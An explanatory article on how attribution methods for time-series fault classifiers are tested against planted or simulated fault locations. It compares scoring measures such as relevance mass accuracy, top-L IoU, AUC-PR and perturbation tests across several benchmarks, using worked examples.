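# Testing explanations of time-series classifiers against known fault locations

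## What an explanation is compared with, and how the match is scored

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input by how much it influenced the model's output. Researchers developed most of these methods for images and later applied them to models that use sensor data, such as motor vibration, power line voltage or water plant pressure. The scores are easy to produce but hard to check, because recordings from real machines seldom include labels for the moments that revealed the fault. Some researchers therefore use signals in which the fault's location is known beforehand, and measure how well the attribution matches it.

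Suppose a model receives ten seconds of signal from a pump's single vibration sensor and labels it "faulty". An attribution method then shades the fourth second heavily and the seventh and eighth more lightly. To check whether the shaded part is the fault, an engineer needs an independent record of where the fault lies and a rule for how much overlap counts as a match. If the shading and the record don't match, she still can't tell whether the method misdescribed the model or correctly described a model that relies on something other than the fault.

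A time-series classifier takes a sequence of readings $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ over $N$ time steps and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "healthy" and "faulty". Engineers train an anomaly detector only on normal operation, and it raises an alarm when new readings depart from the normal pattern, without naming a class of fault. For either model, an attribution is a list of scores $r = (r_1, \dots, r_N)$, one per time step, or one per sensor where there are several. A saliency map is the same list drawn over the signal. A ground-truth mask records the known position of the fault in the same form, with a one at every step where the fault is present and a zero everywhere else.

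### How the methods produce their scores

The oldest of the common methods uses the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) measures the importance of each pixel in an image by the size of the derivative of a class score with respect to that pixel. In the pump signal, a large gradient at a time step means that a slight change in that reading would change the "faulty" score a lot.

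Gradients break down where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the whole reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral reference input $x'$, the baseline, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

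$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline.

Occlusion needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over an image and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell at each position. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to voltage recordings, using a 60-sample window that moves one sample at a time.

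*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random pieces removed and collects the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Chen and colleagues use 128 copies and pieces 16 samples wide for their voltage recordings.

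SHAP uses a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). It reveals the input's features to the model one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected output, and averages that shift over every possible order. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so in practice the paper's Kernel SHAP method estimates the values by weighted regression on a sample of combinations.

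Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along the signal and pass the responses from layer to layer. It takes the responses of the last convolutional layer, weights each filter's responses by the average gradient of the class score with respect to them, adds up the weighted responses and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is as coarse as that layer, 14 by 14 cells for a typical image network of the time, and has to be stretched to the length of the input.

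These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while averaging over orders, as SHAP does, gives each input half. Changing the baseline can also change how credit is divided. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this for a model that multiplies two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1). Integrated gradients split the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) but give it all to the second input from a baseline of (1, 0). The paper also describes a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below .5.

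A baseline is hard to choose for sensor data because a vibration signal has no obvious equivalent to a black image, which is a fairly natural way to represent "nothing". A common choice is zero after standardising the series, which is the signal's own average. But for a pump that always vibrates, a flat stretch at the average would itself be an odd reading.

### Where a known location comes from

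A fault's location is known most reliably when the experimenter plants the fault. The experimenter generates a background signal, adds a pattern inside a chosen window and stores the window as the mask, which gives the pattern's position to the exact time step. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) implements this procedure in software, with noise, random walks or seasonal curves as backgrounds and peaks, troughs or pulses as planted features. Planting can also guarantee that nothing else in the signal separates the classes, but only if the experimenter is careful. Baer warns that the generating process may leave other differences between the classes, for instance in their overall signal statistics, and a model can learn those instead.

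A simulator gives nearly the same certainty with more realistic signals. Chen and colleagues describe a recorded voltage as a clean sine wave plus a disturbance $d[n]$ plus noise. Because they know the disturbance at every sample, their mask is simply

$$m[n] = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |d[n]| > \varepsilon, \ \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest disturbance they regard as meaningful. The mask owes nothing to the classifier or to the attribution method. It does shift with $\varepsilon$, which matters for disturbances that fade in or out gradually, and it cannot settle whether the simulated grid resembles a real one.

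Experimenters can also cause a fault in a working system, for example by closing a valve in a test plant or disabling a disk in a storage cluster. They log the time and the component, but not how the fault spreads. If pressure drops downstream two minutes after the valve closes, the sensor there records a real effect of the fault even though nobody touched that sensor, so an attribution that marks it is not obviously wrong.

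A fault's location can also be calculated from physics, as a frequency rather than a time. A damaged spot on the ring of a ball bearing produces a small impact each time a ball rolls over it, so the bearing's dimensions and the shaft's speed determine how many impacts occur per second. The mask marks the corresponding frequencies. If the speed is right, the fault's signature belongs at those frequencies, but it may not rise above the noise in a given recording, and another part of the machine may be active at the same frequencies.

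Expert annotation is the only option for many real recordings, but it gives the weakest guarantee, because it marks where a person sees the fault and the model may rely on another cue. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) raise this objection in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* to scoring image explanations against boxes that people drew around objects. They cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and that labelled an empty green hillside a "herd of sheep". For such a model, an explanation that stayed inside the box would be misleading. Their benchmark uses computer-generated scenes on a uniform grey floor, so the background holds no information.

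### Plausible and faithful

An attribution is plausible if it highlights where the fault is, according to an expert or the physics. It is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, whether or not that is the fault. Every score that compares an attribution with a mask measures plausibility directly, but it measures faithfulness only when there is separate reason to think the model uses the data inside the mask.

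Suppose that all the faulty pumps were recorded with a different data logger, which adds a faint hum to the last two seconds of each file. A classifier could reach high accuracy from the hum alone. A faithful attribution would highlight those two seconds and miss the fault, so it would get a low localisation score despite describing the classifier accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this kind in text. Their classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. No reader would call the explanation plausible, but it was useful because it exposed the flaw in the data.

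The opposite failure, in which an explanation matches the mask without reflecting the model, is harder to notice. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that suppresses negative values on the way back through the network. Sarpong and Commey report that Adebayo and colleagues found its maps look much the same after the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Such maps can't contain much information about the model, but they can still trace the outline of an object or the edges of a spike in a sensor signal, and so overlap with the mask.

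In a middle case, the model uses only part of the fault. A disturbance may last three seconds, for example, but the classifier may need only its abrupt start. *GECOBench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of text models, argues that an explanation marking only some of the altered words must count as equally correct as one marking all of them, since the model may need only some. This rule is reasonable for judging faithfulness, but an engineer who wants the full extent of a fault will want a different one. The choice of score determines which of the two rules applies.

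### Scoring one map in four ways

Divide the pump's ten seconds into ten steps, and let the fault occupy steps 4 to 6. The attribution is as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | .05 | .50 | .02 | .10 | .20 | .13 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA), which Arras and colleagues introduced, is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask. With $M$ for the set of masked steps,

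$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i}$$

The scores above add up to 1, so RMA is .50 + .02 + .10 = .62. An even spread over all ten steps would give about half that, .30. But most of the .62 comes from a single step, and step 5, in the middle of the fault, gets almost nothing. *GECOBench* illustrates the same property with a four-word sentence in which two words matter. An explanation that gives .9 to one of them and nothing to the other still scores .9. Arras and colleagues wanted a score that behaves this way because a classifier may rely on only part of an object.

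RMA also requires non-negative scores. Several of the methods give negative scores to inputs that are evidence against the class, so Chen and colleagues first convert these scores to absolute values. Strong evidence against a fault then counts the same as strong evidence for it.

Top-$L$ intersection over union (IoU) discards the sizes of the scores. If the mask has $L$ steps, one takes the set $T_L$ of the $L$ highest-scored steps and computes

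$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T_L \cap M|}{|T_L \cup M|}$$

The three highest-scored steps are 4, 7 and 8. One of them lies in the mask and the union contains five steps (4 to 8), so the IoU is 1/5 = .20. Three steps drawn at random would also average .20, so by this score the map is no better than chance. With $k$ correct steps the score is $k/(2L - k)$, so two correct steps out of three give only .50. Chen and colleagues point out that fixing the number of selected steps at $L$ removes the need to choose a threshold. However, it requires knowing how long the fault is, which an engineer at a real pump would not know.

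The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) treats the attribution as a search result. One lowers a threshold $t$ from the highest score to the lowest and retrieves the steps that reach it. At each threshold, $TP$ is the number of retrieved steps inside the mask, $FP$ the number outside it, and $P$ the total number of masked steps:

$$\mathrm{Precision}(t) = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \mathrm{Recall}(t) = \frac{TP}{P}, \qquad \text{AUC-PR} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{Precision}\; d(\mathrm{Recall})$$

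In the example, the order of retrieval is 4, 7, 8, 6, 3, 5. The masked steps are at ranks 1, 4 and 6, where precision is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/6. The stepwise average precision is the mean of these three values, .67. Software that joins the points of the curve with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1, computes .62 from the same ranking, which equals the RMA only by coincidence. Such gaps shrink in longer series, but numbers from two studies are comparable only if both computed the area the same way.

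The chance level for AUC-PR is the share of steps that the mask covers, .30 here. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, subtract it so that they can compare faults of different lengths:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - P/N}{1 - P/N}$$

Zero then means no better than chance and 1 means perfect; the example scores .52. This somewhat overstates the map's performance in a series as short as ten steps, because a random ranking averages about .45 there, which is above the covered share. The random average approaches the covered share only as the series grows.

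The pointing game is cruder than any of these. It uses only the highest score, and counts a hit if the step with that score lies in the mask. Here that is step 4, which is in the mask, so the map scores a hit. Arras and colleagues note that on photographs, always pointing to the centre can score well because the object tends to be there. The same problem arises with time series when the fault always begins at the same moment, so careful experimenters randomise its position.

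The differences are clearer in a second map, where steps 4, 5 and 6 each receive .14 and the other seven share the remaining .58 equally, at about .083 each. On a screen, this looks like a slightly darker band on a uniform background.

| Score | First map | Foggy map | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | .62 | .42 | .30 |
| Top-3 IoU | .20 | 1.00 | .20 |
| Stepwise average precision | .67 | 1.00 | about .45 |
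| Highest score in the mask | hit | hit | hit in 30% of cases |

The first map is clearly better by RMA, but the foggy map is perfect by the two scores that depend only on order. All three scores are calculated correctly. An engineer who wants to see at a glance where to look would probably prefer the first map, while a program that extracts the top few steps and passes them on would do better with the foggy one.

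The length of the fault can affect these scores more than the quality of the map does. If the fault fills nine of the ten steps, an even spread of attribution has an RMA of .90, and the top-9 IoU is at least .80 for any map. Chen and colleagues point out that high scores are trivial to achieve for disturbances such as harmonics, which distort the whole waveform, and that good maps can be distinguished from bad ones only on short events. A mean over many kinds of fault is therefore hard to interpret without the length of each.

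### Two measures that need no mask

Researchers compare localisation with two measures of accuracy that don't use the location of the fault. One is the model's accuracy, the share of unseen recordings that it labels correctly, which is the same whichever attribution method is applied. It matters for localisation because a model that cannot tell faulty recordings from healthy ones has learned nothing about the fault that an explanation could reveal. The work on machine sounds directly tests whether high accuracy shows that the model is using the fault.

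The other is the perturbation test. The experimenter overwrites the highest-scored inputs with zeros or random noise, runs the model again, and measures how far its accuracy or its confidence in the class falls. In the pump example, this means overwriting steps 4, 7 and 8. If the probability of "faulty" dropped from .95 to .30, the attribution would pass, because the model depends on those inputs. But two of the three steps lie outside the fault, and the IoU would still be at chance. The test is meant to measure faithfulness. Baer and colleagues use it alongside AUC-PR to answer a different question, but they expect the two to agree, because removing the steps that distinguish the classes should also reduce the model's performance. Their version, the degradation score, compares removing the highest-scored steps first with removing the lowest-scored first.

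A large drop in the score does not prove that the classifier relied on the altered part of the signal. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall because the altered input is unlike anything the network was trained on, as a vibration signal with three seconds blanked out would be. Hooker and colleagues, whose procedure Sarpong and Commey describe, avoid this problem by training a new model on the altered data and checking whether it does worse than one trained after random removals. Arras and colleagues reply that the new model is no longer the one whose decisions needed explaining. Sundararajan and colleagues had tried to devise an empirical test without such problems but gave up, because no test they could think of distinguished between the side effects of altering the data, errors in the model and errors in the attribution method.

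## Signals planted in noise: the 2020 benchmark and its successors

Much of the work that plants features in artificial sensor data builds on a benchmark from the University of Maryland. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated recordings of pure noise, shifted a known block of readings up for one class and down for the other, and trained networks to tell the classes apart. They then checked whether the attributions highlighted that block.

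Each recording has 50 sensors and 50 time steps, so 2,500 readings. The background $b$ comes from one of seven random processes, among them plain Gaussian noise, a noisy sine wave and autoregressive series, in which each value depends partly on the one before. Every sensor has its own independent background. With $m$ for the ground-truth mask and $y$ for the class, +1 or −1, the reading of sensor $i$ at time $t$ is

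$$x_{i,t} = b_{i,t} + y\,\mu\, m_{i,t}, \qquad \mu = 1$$

The block has ten layouts, which combine with seven backgrounds to make 70 datasets. A follow-up paper, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021), lists the sizes. The "middle box" covers 30 steps of 30 sensors, or 36% of the readings, and its small version covers 15 steps of 15 sensors, or 9%. "Rare time" shifts 40 sensors for six steps, and "rare feature" shifts six sensors for 40 steps. Each of these four has a fixed version and one where the block moves from recording to recording. In the other two layouts, the class depends on the position of a 20-by-20 block, not on the direction of the shift, so the formula above does not apply to them.

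Ismail and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on each of four networks. The networks were an LSTM, which processes the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward; an LSTM variant that can also access earlier inputs directly; a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis; and a Transformer, which compares every time step with every other. The methods included the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, several approximations of SHAP, such as DeepSHAP, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. As a control, they randomly shuffled the scores from a real attribution. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

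### Weighted precision and recall

The scoring combines a perturbation test with a comparison against the mask. The perturbation test ranks the readings by attribution and selects from the top until the selected readings hold a share $d$ of the total attribution, with $d$ going from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. At each level, it replaces the selected readings with fresh draws from the background process and measures the network's accuracy. Because the replacements are ordinary background noise, the test avoids the unfamiliar inputs that are a problem for most perturbation tests.

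The comparison with the mask uses the same selected set $S_d$. With $M$ for the masked readings and $r_i$ for the scores,

$$\mathrm{Precision}(d) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_d \cap M} r_i}{\sum_{i \in S_d} r_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Recall}(d) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_d \cap M} r_i}{\sum_{i \in M} r_i}$$

The AUP and the AUR are the areas under the precision and recall curves across all levels of $d$, and the AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. At $d$ = 100%, precision equals the relevance mass accuracy. On the pump's first map from the previous section, $d$ = 70% selects steps 4 and 7, with scores of .50 and .20. Precision is .50/.70 = .71 and recall is .50/.62 = .81.

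That recall is high for a selection that contains only one of the three faulty steps; a plain count would give .33. The weighted version divides by the attribution that the method placed inside the mask, so a faulty step with a score of zero drops out of the sum. A map with all its weight on a single faulty step would have perfect recall. Ismail and colleagues introduced the measure to test whether a method identifies all the informative readings, but the formula can't really show that.

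### When, but not which sensor

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did. With the LSTM, the accuracy curves for real attributions were hard to distinguish from the curve for shuffled ones. The table gives results for the TCN. A lower number in the accuracy columns means accuracy fell faster as the top-scored readings were removed, which counts as better in a perturbation test.

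| Method | Middle box: AUPR | AUP | Accuracy area | Moving box: AUPR | AUP | Accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .331 | .328 | 64.9 | .225 | .229 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad | .294 | .300 | 64.0 | .241 | .247 | 92.9 |
| DeepSHAP | .344 | .344 | 68.3 | .288 | .288 | 94.1 |
| Gradient with rescaling | .399 | .381 | 62.2 | .335 | .326 | 84.0 |

The table has no row for random scores, but their AUP can be roughly estimated from the size of the box. The box covers 36% of the readings, so random scores would put about 36% of their weight in it, and their AUP should be near .36, or a little less depending on how the area calculation handles the first level. The plain gradient is therefore about at chance on the middle box and well below chance on the moving one.

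On the middle box, the two kinds of score also rank the three unmodified methods in opposite orders. SmoothGrad has the steepest fall in accuracy but the worst match with the mask, while DeepSHAP has the shallowest fall and the best match. Across the benchmark, Ismail and colleagues found that the methods with the steepest falls mostly had the lowest precision and recall. They concluded that a steep fall does not show that a method has found the right inputs. Baer and colleagues studied this disagreement between the scores in controlled experiments in 2025.

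Methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every sensor at those steps, whether or not it carried the shift. Along the sensor axis, recall was very high and precision very low. An engineer with 50 sensors on a pump could use such a map to see when something happened, but not which sensors were involved.

To find the source of the confusion, Ismail and colleagues gave the same grids to an ordinary image network, which treats time and sensors as the two dimensions of an image. Its maps separated informative from uninformative sensors. The researchers also cut 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits into series of different shapes. The TCN's maps were readable when the digit was a single series of 784 steps, but were harder to interpret when it was split between just two sensors of 392 steps each. The researchers leave the mathematical cause open. They warn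 against treating sensor data as images in general, because doing so often lowers accuracy.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time and sensors separately:

1. Set all sensors at one time step to zero, recompute the attribution map, and add up the absolute changes across the whole map. The sum is that step's time score.
2. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, do the same with one sensor at a time to obtain sensor scores.
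3. Multiply the time score by the sensor score.

The procedure measures changes in the attribution map, not in the model's output, so its results depend on the attribution method used. It sharpened most maps but not those of SmoothGrad, perhaps because SmoothGrad adds random noise. Applied to the gradient, it gave the best figures in the table, although its AUP of .381 on the middle box is still close to the chance level estimated above. It also requires many attribution maps. If a tenth of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, one recording requires 50 + 5 × 50 = 300. A variant that scores each sensor once for the whole recording requires 100.

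### Changing the training instead of the method

A year later, the 2021 study by Ismail and colleagues left the attribution methods alone and changed how the network learns. During saliency-guided training, the procedure finds the $k$ inputs with the smallest gradients and overwrites them with random values to make a second input $\tilde X$. It then penalises the network if its answers to the two inputs differ:

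$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error on } X \; + \; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ was 1 throughout. The penalty stays low only if the network's output depends very little on the inputs whose gradients are already small, so irrelevant inputs should end up with gradients near zero.

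The researchers tested this on the same ten layouts and subtracted the score of random attributions, which avoids the problem with the 2020 table. The figures are mean differences in AUP, so zero means performance no better than chance.

| Network | Gradient, normal training | Gradient, guided | Integrated gradients, normal training | Integrated gradients, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −.113 | −.119 | −.083 | −.024 |
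| LSTM that looks back | .060 | .118 | .188 | .245 |
| TCN | .106 | .168 | .233 | .291 |
| Transformer | −.054 | −.062 | .061 | .044 |

Guided training helped the TCN and the modified LSTM with every explanation method tested. It barely improved the Transformer's precision and sometimes lowered it. All the networks classified 99% or 100% of the test recordings correctly, so accuracy was no guide to which ones would yield usable maps.

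The study describes negative values as similar to random assignment, which understates how poor they are. On the fixed middle box, the ordinary LSTM's gradient scored .28 below random, and random assignment itself can hardly score above .36, so almost none of the attribution fell inside the box. This is probably because LSTM gradients are known to fade for early inputs, which leaves most of the attribution on the last few time steps. In a separate experiment with early, middle and late blocks, precision and recall rose as the block moved later, and guided training largely removed that bias.

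The share of inputs to overwrite would be hard to choose outside a benchmark. It should reflect how much of a recording is irrelevant, and an engineer who knew that for a real machine would already know a good deal about the fault. The researchers used values from 2% to 80% on these layouts. The procedure also slows training, from 24 to 75 seconds per pass over a standard image dataset.

### The objection to a constant shift

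In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) raised two objections to the 2020 data. First, the classes differ in their average level, a static property, so a network can classify them without learning anything about time. Second, comparing an explanation with the mask assumes that the network uses all of the planted block and nothing outside it.

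A short calculation supports both points for the Gaussian backgrounds. A model that only adds up all 2,500 readings would make almost no errors, because the middle box contributes +900 or −900 to the total and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 50. It would do so even with a moving box, without locating it. The model's gradient is the same everywhere, so a faithful gradient map would be uniform and would score at chance. A network could also ignore most of a fixed box, since the average of any nine of its 900 readings is enough for about 99.9% accuracy. Even if the trained networks did neither of these things exactly, a low score on this benchmark could come from the network's strategy as easily as from a defect in the attribution method.

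Turbé and colleagues therefore built a dataset that requires a classifier to use information about change over time. Each recording has six sensors and about 500 steps. Two of the sensors contain a sine wave that lasts 100 steps, and the class depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies exceeds a threshold. A classifier needs both waves to determine the class, and the average level of the signal doesn't help.

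They also changed the perturbation test. During training they overwrote up to 80% of each series with random values, in short runs, so that the network had already seen damaged inputs when the test began. If $S(X)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $\bar X$ the damaged input, the relative drop is

$$\tilde S = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

Their first score is the area under $\tilde S$ as the test removes more and more of the highest-scored readings. The second combines it with the area $A_{\text{bottom}}$ obtained by removing the lowest-scored readings first:

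$$F = \frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}} + (1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}$$

The paper calls this a harmonic mean but omits the usual factor of 2. A perfect method would therefore score .5, so the best reported result of .303 is better than it looks.

On the synthetic data with a Transformer, a sampling estimate of SHAP values and a gradient-based version both reached .943 on the first score, and integrated gradients reached .929. Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values by regression, reached .362, below the .407 for random attributions. It also did worse than random on a bidirectional LSTM and barely better on a convolutional network. The regression probably had too few samples to separate the effects of about 3,000 inputs.

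None of these scores uses the mask. Turbé and colleagues knew where the waves were but deliberately kept the scores independent of any judgement about what the network ought to use, so a high score means that a method found inputs that matter to the network. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes their software, InterpretTime, as effective for ranking methods and contrasts it with a test that fills the gaps with values from a recording of the opposite class. This replacement may add evidence for the other class as well as remove evidence for the first.

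Turbé and colleagues also compared the share of attribution removed with the resulting drop in probability, and the two did not match for any method. An input with a score of .10 matters more than one with .05, but it does not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. Relevance mass accuracy and weighted precision, which both use a mask, treat the scores as shares. A measure based only on rank avoids that assumption.

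Averages can also hide failures on individual recordings. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, removed the 15% of readings that DeepSHAP scored highest on a synthetic dataset and found a mean drop of .66. In two of the four recordings they show, the selected readings cluster in the short wave that determines the class, and the drop is large. In the other two, the selected readings are scattered across the whole series, and the drop is close to zero. A small drop can also occur because a recording lies so far from the boundary between the classes that removing readings hardly affects it, but the known position of the wave makes it fairly clear that DeepSHAP missed it. Wei and colleagues propose looking at the skewness and tail weight of the drops across recordings as well as their mean.

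### Evidence that the mask leaves out

Until recently, each research group wrote its own generator. Ismail and colleagues generated their backgrounds with a package called TimeSynth, which does not record where a feature lies. Baer's 2026 package, xaitimesynth, combines generation, masks and scoring. In one example, the first class has a smooth pulse and the second a burst of oscillation, each filling 30% of a 100-step series at a random position. With several sensors, the user can align the features or place them independently. The package computes eight localisation scores, including AUC-PR and relevance mass accuracy, but does not produce attributions or run perturbation tests.

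The package cannot rule out the accidental class differences that Baer warns of. Standardisation, for example, could introduce one. A pulse raises a series' average, while an oscillation does not, so subtracting each series' own average lowers the background around every pulse. A network can then recognise the class from stretches that the mask marks as empty.

Four datasets from the same year show how such a leak can affect the scores, because two of them contain one by design. *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that cuts a recording into patches, sends each patch to specialised sub-networks and adds up the patches' contributions to get the prediction. These contributions serve as the attribution. To test them, the researchers generated recordings in three classes, each with four channels and 128 steps, on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of .18. Patterns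 of 16 steps, such as a square wave or a bump, define the class, and the mask marks only those patterns.

In the two "context" datasets, the whole last channel also carries a weak offset that depends on the class, and the mask leaves this offset out. The two "distractor" datasets have no offset but contain one or three conspicuous patterns unrelated to the class. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. FIT is an earlier perturbation method designed for time series.

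| Method | Localized-Context (one pattern, offset) | Composition-Context (two patterns, offset) | Distractor (two patterns) | Multi-Distractor (two patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .199 | .389 | .392 | .396 |
| Gradient | .148 | .317 | .512 | .492 |
| Integrated gradients | .256 | .458 | .734 | .657 |
| FIT | .353 | .510 | .578 | .589 |
| AnchorMoE | .584 | .643 | .799 | .746 |

Composition-Context and Distractor come close to a controlled comparison, since both have two patterns and nearly the same chance level. Integrated gradients score .734 with a distractor and .458 with the offset. The plain gradient falls from clearly above random to clearly below it. AnchorMoE also drops, by .156.

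Xie and colleagues attribute the low scores to weaknesses in the older methods. But the offset is also real evidence that a network could easily learn to use. Averaged over 128 steps, the noise has a standard error of only .016, so an offset of .05, invisible in any single reading, would stand out by about three standard errors. An accurate attribution for a network that used the offset would spread across the entire series and score lower as a result. Another possible explanation is that strong patterns push the output to where it levels off, which would make the gradient small at exactly the marked steps. Deleting the offset from the test recordings and checking whether accuracy falls would help to separate these two explanations.

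Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model with poor grounding "will accurately report its reliance on background noise", and they designed AnchorMoE to rely on compact patterns. Its high scores suggest that it relies on them more than the alternatives do. The sum of contributions is exact, but each patch's contribution also depends on a comparison with the average of all patches, so some information from the offset could count towards a patch inside the mask.

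The distractor columns are the fairer test because the mask matches the evidence better there. Integrated gradients (2017) ranks second on these columns, behind AnchorMoE. FIT and two other methods built for time series score lower.

### When the planted place is the only one

Results can be very good when the signal is present only where it was planted. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) covers forecasting, not classification, but plants its signal in the same way. Its input windows have eight sensors and 24 steps. One sensor predicts the future only at steps 8 to 11, and another only at steps 16 to 19. The background at each step does not depend on earlier steps, so neighbouring steps hold no trace of the signal.

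TempShap applies the SHAP rule to individual readings, but it credits each reading with the reduction in squared forecast error rather than the shift in the model's output. It sets hidden readings to their training average and runs every random order again in reverse. Because the calculation uses the actual outcome, TempShap can explain a forecast's error only once that outcome is known.

The two planted stretches are centred on 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap's attributions centred on 9.7 and 17.0. Both sensors ranked at the top. However, a centre of gravity can be nearly right even when some of the attribution falls outside the planted stretch. Attribution spread evenly over the window would centre on 11.5, and both estimates are shifted slightly towards that value, as they would be if about a tenth of the attribution were spread over the whole window. In a second test with narrower stretches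 centred on 9 and 17, TempShap's attributions centred on 9.4 and 16.4. A method that scores groups of sensors over longer segments put the centres at 13.0 and 11.5, in the wrong order.

Zhao and colleagues also tested duplicate evidence, which is abundant in the 2020 boxes. They gave a forecaster two noisy copies of one useful signal. Removing one sensor at a time assigned the pair only half of their joint value, because the remaining copy still supplied much of the same information. TempShap assigned them 104%. When the copies were only weakly correlated, the two approaches gave similar results within a wide margin of error. Occlusion with a small window could therefore understate the importance of a long, uniform fault even if the network uses all of it.

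### What the noise cannot imitate

Besides exact masks and unlimited recordings, planted signals give researchers a known background. In the 2021 study, Ismail and colleagues removed pixels from handwritten digits in three ways. Replacing them with the true black background gave one curve of falling accuracy. Replacing them with the average pixel value gave a different curve, as did retraining the network on the altered images. The researchers argue that perturbation tests may be unreliable unless one knows what uninformative data look like, which one seldom does for a real machine.

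The drawback is that the planted faults are very simple. In the 2020 layouts, the shift begins and ends at the same time in all the affected sensors, which are otherwise unconnected. The effect of a blocked pipe would reach one sensor first and others later, perhaps in a weaker form. A generator could add such delays, but whoever writes it would then have to decide whether the mask covers only the first sensor or all of them.

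These datasets also represent faults with several causes poorly. A real "faulty" label may cover a worn seal in one recording and a loose mount in the next, but most of these datasets generate every example of a class in the same way. Where a class has two planted patterns, as in Composition-Context, the mask marks both even if a network can identify the class from only one. Turbé and colleagues avoid this by making the class depend on a sum that combines both waves, so neither wave alone determines it.

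Frequency is harder still. In their dataset, the evidence is how fast the waves oscillate, but a mask over time can mark only where the waves are. An attribution that shaded both waves evenly would match the mask perfectly without showing that frequency affected the decision. If a change of pitch lasted for the whole recording, the mask would cover all of it, and a high score would be as trivial as it is for harmonics.

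## When the overlap score and the perturbation test disagree: eight controlled datasets

Perturbation scores and mask-based scores had conflicted in the 2020 benchmark. In June 2025, Baer and colleagues investigated this conflict by comparing the two kinds of score on simpler signals, with one sensor and one planted feature per recording. The scores still disagreed, often about which class of recordings had the better explanations.

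### Overwriting in both directions

Their perturbation test, the degradation score, damages each recording twice:

1. Rank the time steps by attribution.
2. Overwrite the highest-scored step and record the network's probability for the class. Then overwrite the second-highest step as well, and continue for $m$ steps.
3. Restore the recording and do the same from the bottom of the ranking, starting with the lowest-scored step.
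4. Subtract the first series of probabilities from the second, step by step, and average the differences.

With $p^{\text{high}}_i$ for the probability after overwriting the $i$ highest-scored steps and $p^{\text{low}}_i$ for the $i$ lowest,

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p^{\text{low}}_i - p^{\text{high}}_i\right)$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the steps ranked as unimportant mattered more.

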